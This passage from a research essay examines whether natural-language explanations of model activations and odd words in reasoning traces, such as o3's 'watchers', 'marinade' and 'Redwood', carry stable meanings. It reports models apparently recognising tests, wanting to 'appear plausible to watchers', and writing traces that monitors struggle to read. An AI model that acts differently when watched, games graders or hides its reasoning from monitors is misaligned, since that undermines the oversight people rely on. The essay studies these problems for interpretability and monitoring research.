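The test favors the NLA in another way, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the original activation, which a human reader never sees. A private dialect doesn't seem to explain the failure either, since there was no sign of one in the rewording test. A better way of reading the reconstructor's output might recover more. A small classifier trained on that output was far better than the plain angle at separating original explanations from ones with corrupted wording, but Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the falsified claims.

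### Pointing to a state without explaining it

Anyone can check a claim about a text, but people who audit models are usually more interested in claims about what a model is doing. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test those claims.

They imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, in which case deleting the part about bad news wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt activation. Either way, the score wouldn't depend on what the model was actually deciding.

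Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to go through an internal representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The answer probably wouldn't have changed this way if the representation had not played the role the researchers attributed to it.

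The argument is convincing about the score, but the example assumes that the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction. Anthropic's deletion test can't show how often this happens in real explanations because it covered only claims about the text. Researchers can also test an NLA's explanation by intervening, as they did when they changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered Opus 4.6 with the result. Šekrst and Geld accept such experiments as evidence but object to treating a high reconstruction score as a substitute for them.

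It is harder to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined without mentioning any suspicion, yet an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for references to testing in the explanations of 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such reference. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned in its own text that it was being tested. Among ordinary coding transcripts, two out of 50 (4%) had a reference to testing, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

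More realistic prompts tended to reduce these references, and steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed them in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would react the same way. The word "evaluation" probably refers to something about evaluations, but the evidence for "the model suspects" is weaker. Such phrasing may partly come from the warm start, since the instructions for the summaries told Claude to focus on what a model must be "thinking about".

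### Which readers should understand an explanation?

Dingeto's swap tests one outside reader. Comparing four readers could show where a word gets its effect: the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer, an independent one that started from the same base model, one from another model family, and a person. The outside reconstructors have to learn from ordinary English descriptions, because they could pick up the original pair's code if they learned from its explanations.

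The table shows which readers should be able to use a word, depending on why it works. It is mostly based on reasoning, and "tested" marks the cells with some direct experimental evidence.

| Why the word works | Co-trained reconstructor | Independent, same base model | Another model family | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-adapted code | Yes (tested) | No (tested) | No | No |
| Association specific to one model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
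| Association shared by many models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary meaning | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Yes (partly tested) | Yes (partly tested) |

Dingeto's artificial texts provide the evidence on co-adapted codes and the finding that an independent reconstructor can still use true claims. The rewriting tests also suggest that the co-trained reconstructor relies mostly on ordinary meaning.

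The evidence for another model family is indirect. Denamganaï reports a test by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations written by another model's verbalizer. The switch worsened reconstruction by roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement gained from reinforcement learning. Much of the information therefore remained usable, and Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt. The loss could come from a code, from associations specific to one model, or just from an unfamiliar style. The information that remained usable could include associations that both models have, so the test can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table.

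Evidence about people is even thinner. Two of the Anthropic researchers read 186 explanations and agreed with a grading model 97% of the time about whether each one referred to an evaluation, so they and the grader evidently understood the passages in much the same way. But the researchers didn't test whether readers could use an explanation to pick out the right text or predict what the model would do next. Denamganaï didn't use human readers.

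None of these studies tested the two rows about preexisting associations. The effect of "lack" on both Gemma and Gemini is only indirect evidence, because the word appeared in a prompt, not in an NLA's explanation.

The comparison would also need controls. A reader that fails on an odd word might be bad at the task in general, so it should first succeed with true claims in plain English. People might need background knowledge to understand an explanation of computer code or Korean history. One explanation can also mix all four cases, so the comparison has to change one word or claim at a time. Since single words barely change the reconstruction, the comparison would need many examples.

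Using a language model instead of the person would be faster and cheaper, but it would defeat much of the purpose, because a judge model, like a paraphraser, may share the odd association and fail to flag the word.

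## Do the odd words in reasoning traces have stable meanings?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some of this text is strange. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, once wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" in the middle of a task.

*What is Reasoning* explains that this working, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, is just text. Developers train the model to write it into a scratchpad, and software separates it from the final answer. So a trace is the model's own output, unlike an NLA's explanation, which is a second model's translation of an activation. The model reads its trace as it writes, so the words can influence the answer even if they don't describe how the model reaches it. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore treats the trace as an important part of producing the answer, but not as a faithful explanation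 of how the answer is produced. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that it is tempting to mistake a readable trace for such an explanation.

People who monitor models still read traces as English, so they face the same question about the words as readers of NLA explanations.

### Which words, and what they seem to refer to

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, drew attention to o3's vocabulary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how to find the words o3 overuses in a 2026 follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The method compares how often each word occurs in the traces and in ordinary web text, then picks out the extreme outliers, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows". This comparison shows that o3 overuses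 the words, but not what they mean. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* points out that the words were more common when o3 answered hard science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they don't seem to be a special vocabulary for deception.

The follow-up also found that some words came to refer to different things during training. The tests place the model in a story, for example as an agent that has to record measurements. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable. Later they became more common, and more of their uses referred to something outside the story, such as whoever might be checking or grading the model. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes an o3 trace about wanting to "appear plausible to watchers".

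An English speaker could guess this sense of "watchers", and "scoreboard" is an easy metaphor for a grading system. But these words don't look odd, so spotting them took extensive manual review. They may be more of a problem for a monitor than "marinade", which is noticeably unusual. Manual review would also miss any sense that no person could work out from context.

"Redwood" has a looser meaning, and no single translation fits every case. METR, which evaluates models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as the source of a test. In the tests that OpenAI examined, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

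### Useful text isn't necessarily meaningful text

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied the problem in several models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Jose's main result was that models sometimes write illegible passages in otherwise valid traces, and that removing these passages considerably reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller infer that the passages are useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

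The second step doesn't follow, because text can help a model even if the model doesn't use its meaning. While preparing the paper, Jose suggested in the comments on 1a3orn's post that the words aren't part of the reasoning but still help a little, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Jose also pointed out that deleting words a model would normally write puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could by itself hurt performance.

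Estimates of how common illegible traces are depend partly on who judges them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can follow a trace, some use an AI judge instead, and others test whether a weaker model can use the trace to catch bad answers.

### A private sense, a leftover or a pause?

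1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces, and more than one may apply at once. One is that the words form a more efficient language. In this account, a model starts using a word in a slightly unusual sense, the sense drifts, and the same happens to other words. If the words have acquired stable private meanings this way, removing them should make the model perform much worse. 1a3orn also expects their frequencies to follow the same statistical law as words in human languages.

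The words could also be leftovers that do no work. 1a3orn compares them to the red socks an athlete happened to wear during a few victories and now wears to every important game. The training method makes such accidents likely. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a trace with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ changes the model's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

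where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each token after the text before it, and $A$ is positive if the answer was better than the model's average for that question. Every token gets the same $A$, so a stray "marinade" in a successful trace gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. For a word with no effect on the answer, these pushes cancel out on average. But training uses a limited number of traces, and chance can leave a push in one direction.

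The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar in another model. Apparently random tokens sometimes interrupted its traces. They were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. The tokens still seemed to become more common when successful traces contained them. They were probably sampling accidents, because the detection method looked for rare tokens with less than about a seventh of the probability they would have if all tokens were equally likely. The words that o3 used repeatedly are a different case, so this finding supports the mechanism more than it explains o3.

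The text might instead help because of its length or position. 1a3orn suggests that a stuck model could fill its recent context with nonsense to get away from its old line of thought. In one trace, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then returned to the task. This fits the suggestion, but the trace would look the same if o3 had fallen into a useless loop and eventually got out.

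The table shows how replacing an odd word should affect the rest of the trace and the answer under each explanation. The predictions assume that the replacement has the same number of tokens and that the edit doesn't disturb the model in some other way.

| Explanation | Its supposed private meaning | A synonym for its ordinary meaning | A random word | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable private sense | Little change | Worse | Worse | Worse |
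| Leftover | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Length or position | Little change | Little change | Little change | Worse |

Replacing an odd word with its supposed meaning tells us very little on its own, because all three explanations predict the same result if that meaning is right. We learn more by comparing that result with those of the other replacements, using the controls that any substitution test needs. Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. If "watchers" means "people who may be checking", replacing it with a random word might not affect a maths answer, but it could change whether the model decides to falsify a log.

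No one seems to have published such a test of o3's words. Some people have tried the words in ordinary prompts, but commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* disagree about what this shows. One says that models seem confused by the words in prompts, which is some evidence against the words having a private meaning. Another replies that prompts and traces are separate channels, so a word could work in one and not the other.

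### Tests on whole traces

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built models whose traces were unusual in known ways. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, to replace numbers and key terms with words from a codebook. They trained another copy to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. They then removed each trace, paraphrased it, or replaced it with irrelevant text of the same length, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. The score for paraphrasing is

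$$\frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}$$

A score near 0 means the paraphrase made little difference, and a score near −1 means it made the answer far less likely. As expected, the paraphrase test detected the codebook, and the irrelevant-text test detected the model whose trace didn't have to be about the problem. But the paraphrase signal tended to weaken later in training.

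The score can exaggerate small effects. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 97%, the score is already about −0.5. Liu and colleagues compare each model with its own starting point, which helps, but they also warn that edits can push some models further from familiar text than others. Their models learned these habits from prepared examples, so it is still unclear how well the tests work on words that emerged during reinforcement learning.

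Sullivan and Koller ran a similar check on small models after reinforcement learning. They replaced each trace with one of similar length about a different question. This made the model's original answer much less likely, often by more than 80 percentage points for Qwen, so the length of the trace can't explain its whole effect in these models. But none of the models wrote anything as strange as o3's loops, and an answer can depend on a trace's overall content even if a few of the words have no effect.

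### Why the usage drifts

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a trace $z$, the probability of the answer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The reward depends on this sum, so a model can move its probability from English traces to unreadable ones without losing reward if both kinds lead to the right answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that this permits unlimited drift, measured as the KL divergence from human language to the model. Fine-tuning on written examples limits the drift because it also trains the model to reproduce the example traces.

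Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the maximum reward, but they acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. The highest reward requires putting all the probability on one answer, and that alone makes their measure of drift infinite, even if every trace is in perfect English.

The experiments used base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and school maths problems. Other small models were given part of a trace, without the question, and predicted the answer it was leading to. The answer was harder to predict from Llama's and Gemma's traces after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples. In one trace, Llama called a $100 grooming bill "the total cost of the dog". Qwen's traces showed almost no difference, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered.

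Sullivan and Koller also had copies of each model from other training runs read its traces. Llama and Gemma copies again had more trouble after reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence that each run develops its own way of writing. But these traces might simply be harder for any reader. The fine-tuned copies also all learned from the same written solutions, so we would expect them to understand one another.

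*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reduces the drift by letting a frozen "junior" model take over at word boundaries during training. Training then favors text that the junior can continue, which keeps the main model's word use closer to the junior's. The method wouldn't remove an odd association that both models already had.

### Do newer models still do it?

*The Unintelligibility is Ours* and its discussion report that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still used words like "marinade" and "illusions", while two published traces from GPT-5.2 contained none of them. GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning is odd in a different way, with about 0.55% of its tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the non-Latin words often made sense in their English sentences, so someone who knew both languages could read them with their ordinary meanings.

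Participants mostly agree that o3's traces are stranger than those of most other developers' models, but they disagree about why. Other developers may have trained their models to write readable traces, or their models may have started reinforcement learning with better habits. One of the researchers behind the o3 findings says that the repetitive loops seem to come almost entirely from later safety training, while the earlier training for capability changed what words meant. If so, the loops could be leftovers even though "watchers" has a fairly stable meaning.

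### Learned during training, or there before?

A usage that develops during reinforcement learning differs from an association the model already had. "Lack" shortened Gemma's answers without any change to its weights, whereas "scoreboard" came to refer to outside oversight more often as o3's weights changed. But the drift may have started from an existing association. "Watchers" already suggests people checking on someone, and a model could have learned from ordinary text that "Redwood" is associated with AI safety. Running the same substitutions on a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning would help show how much of the association was already there.

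The distinction can also blur from one model to the next. Participants in the discussion suspect that OpenAI trained later GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. If it did, a usage that o3 developed through reinforcement learning could have reached the later models as ordinary training text, before their own reinforcement learning began.
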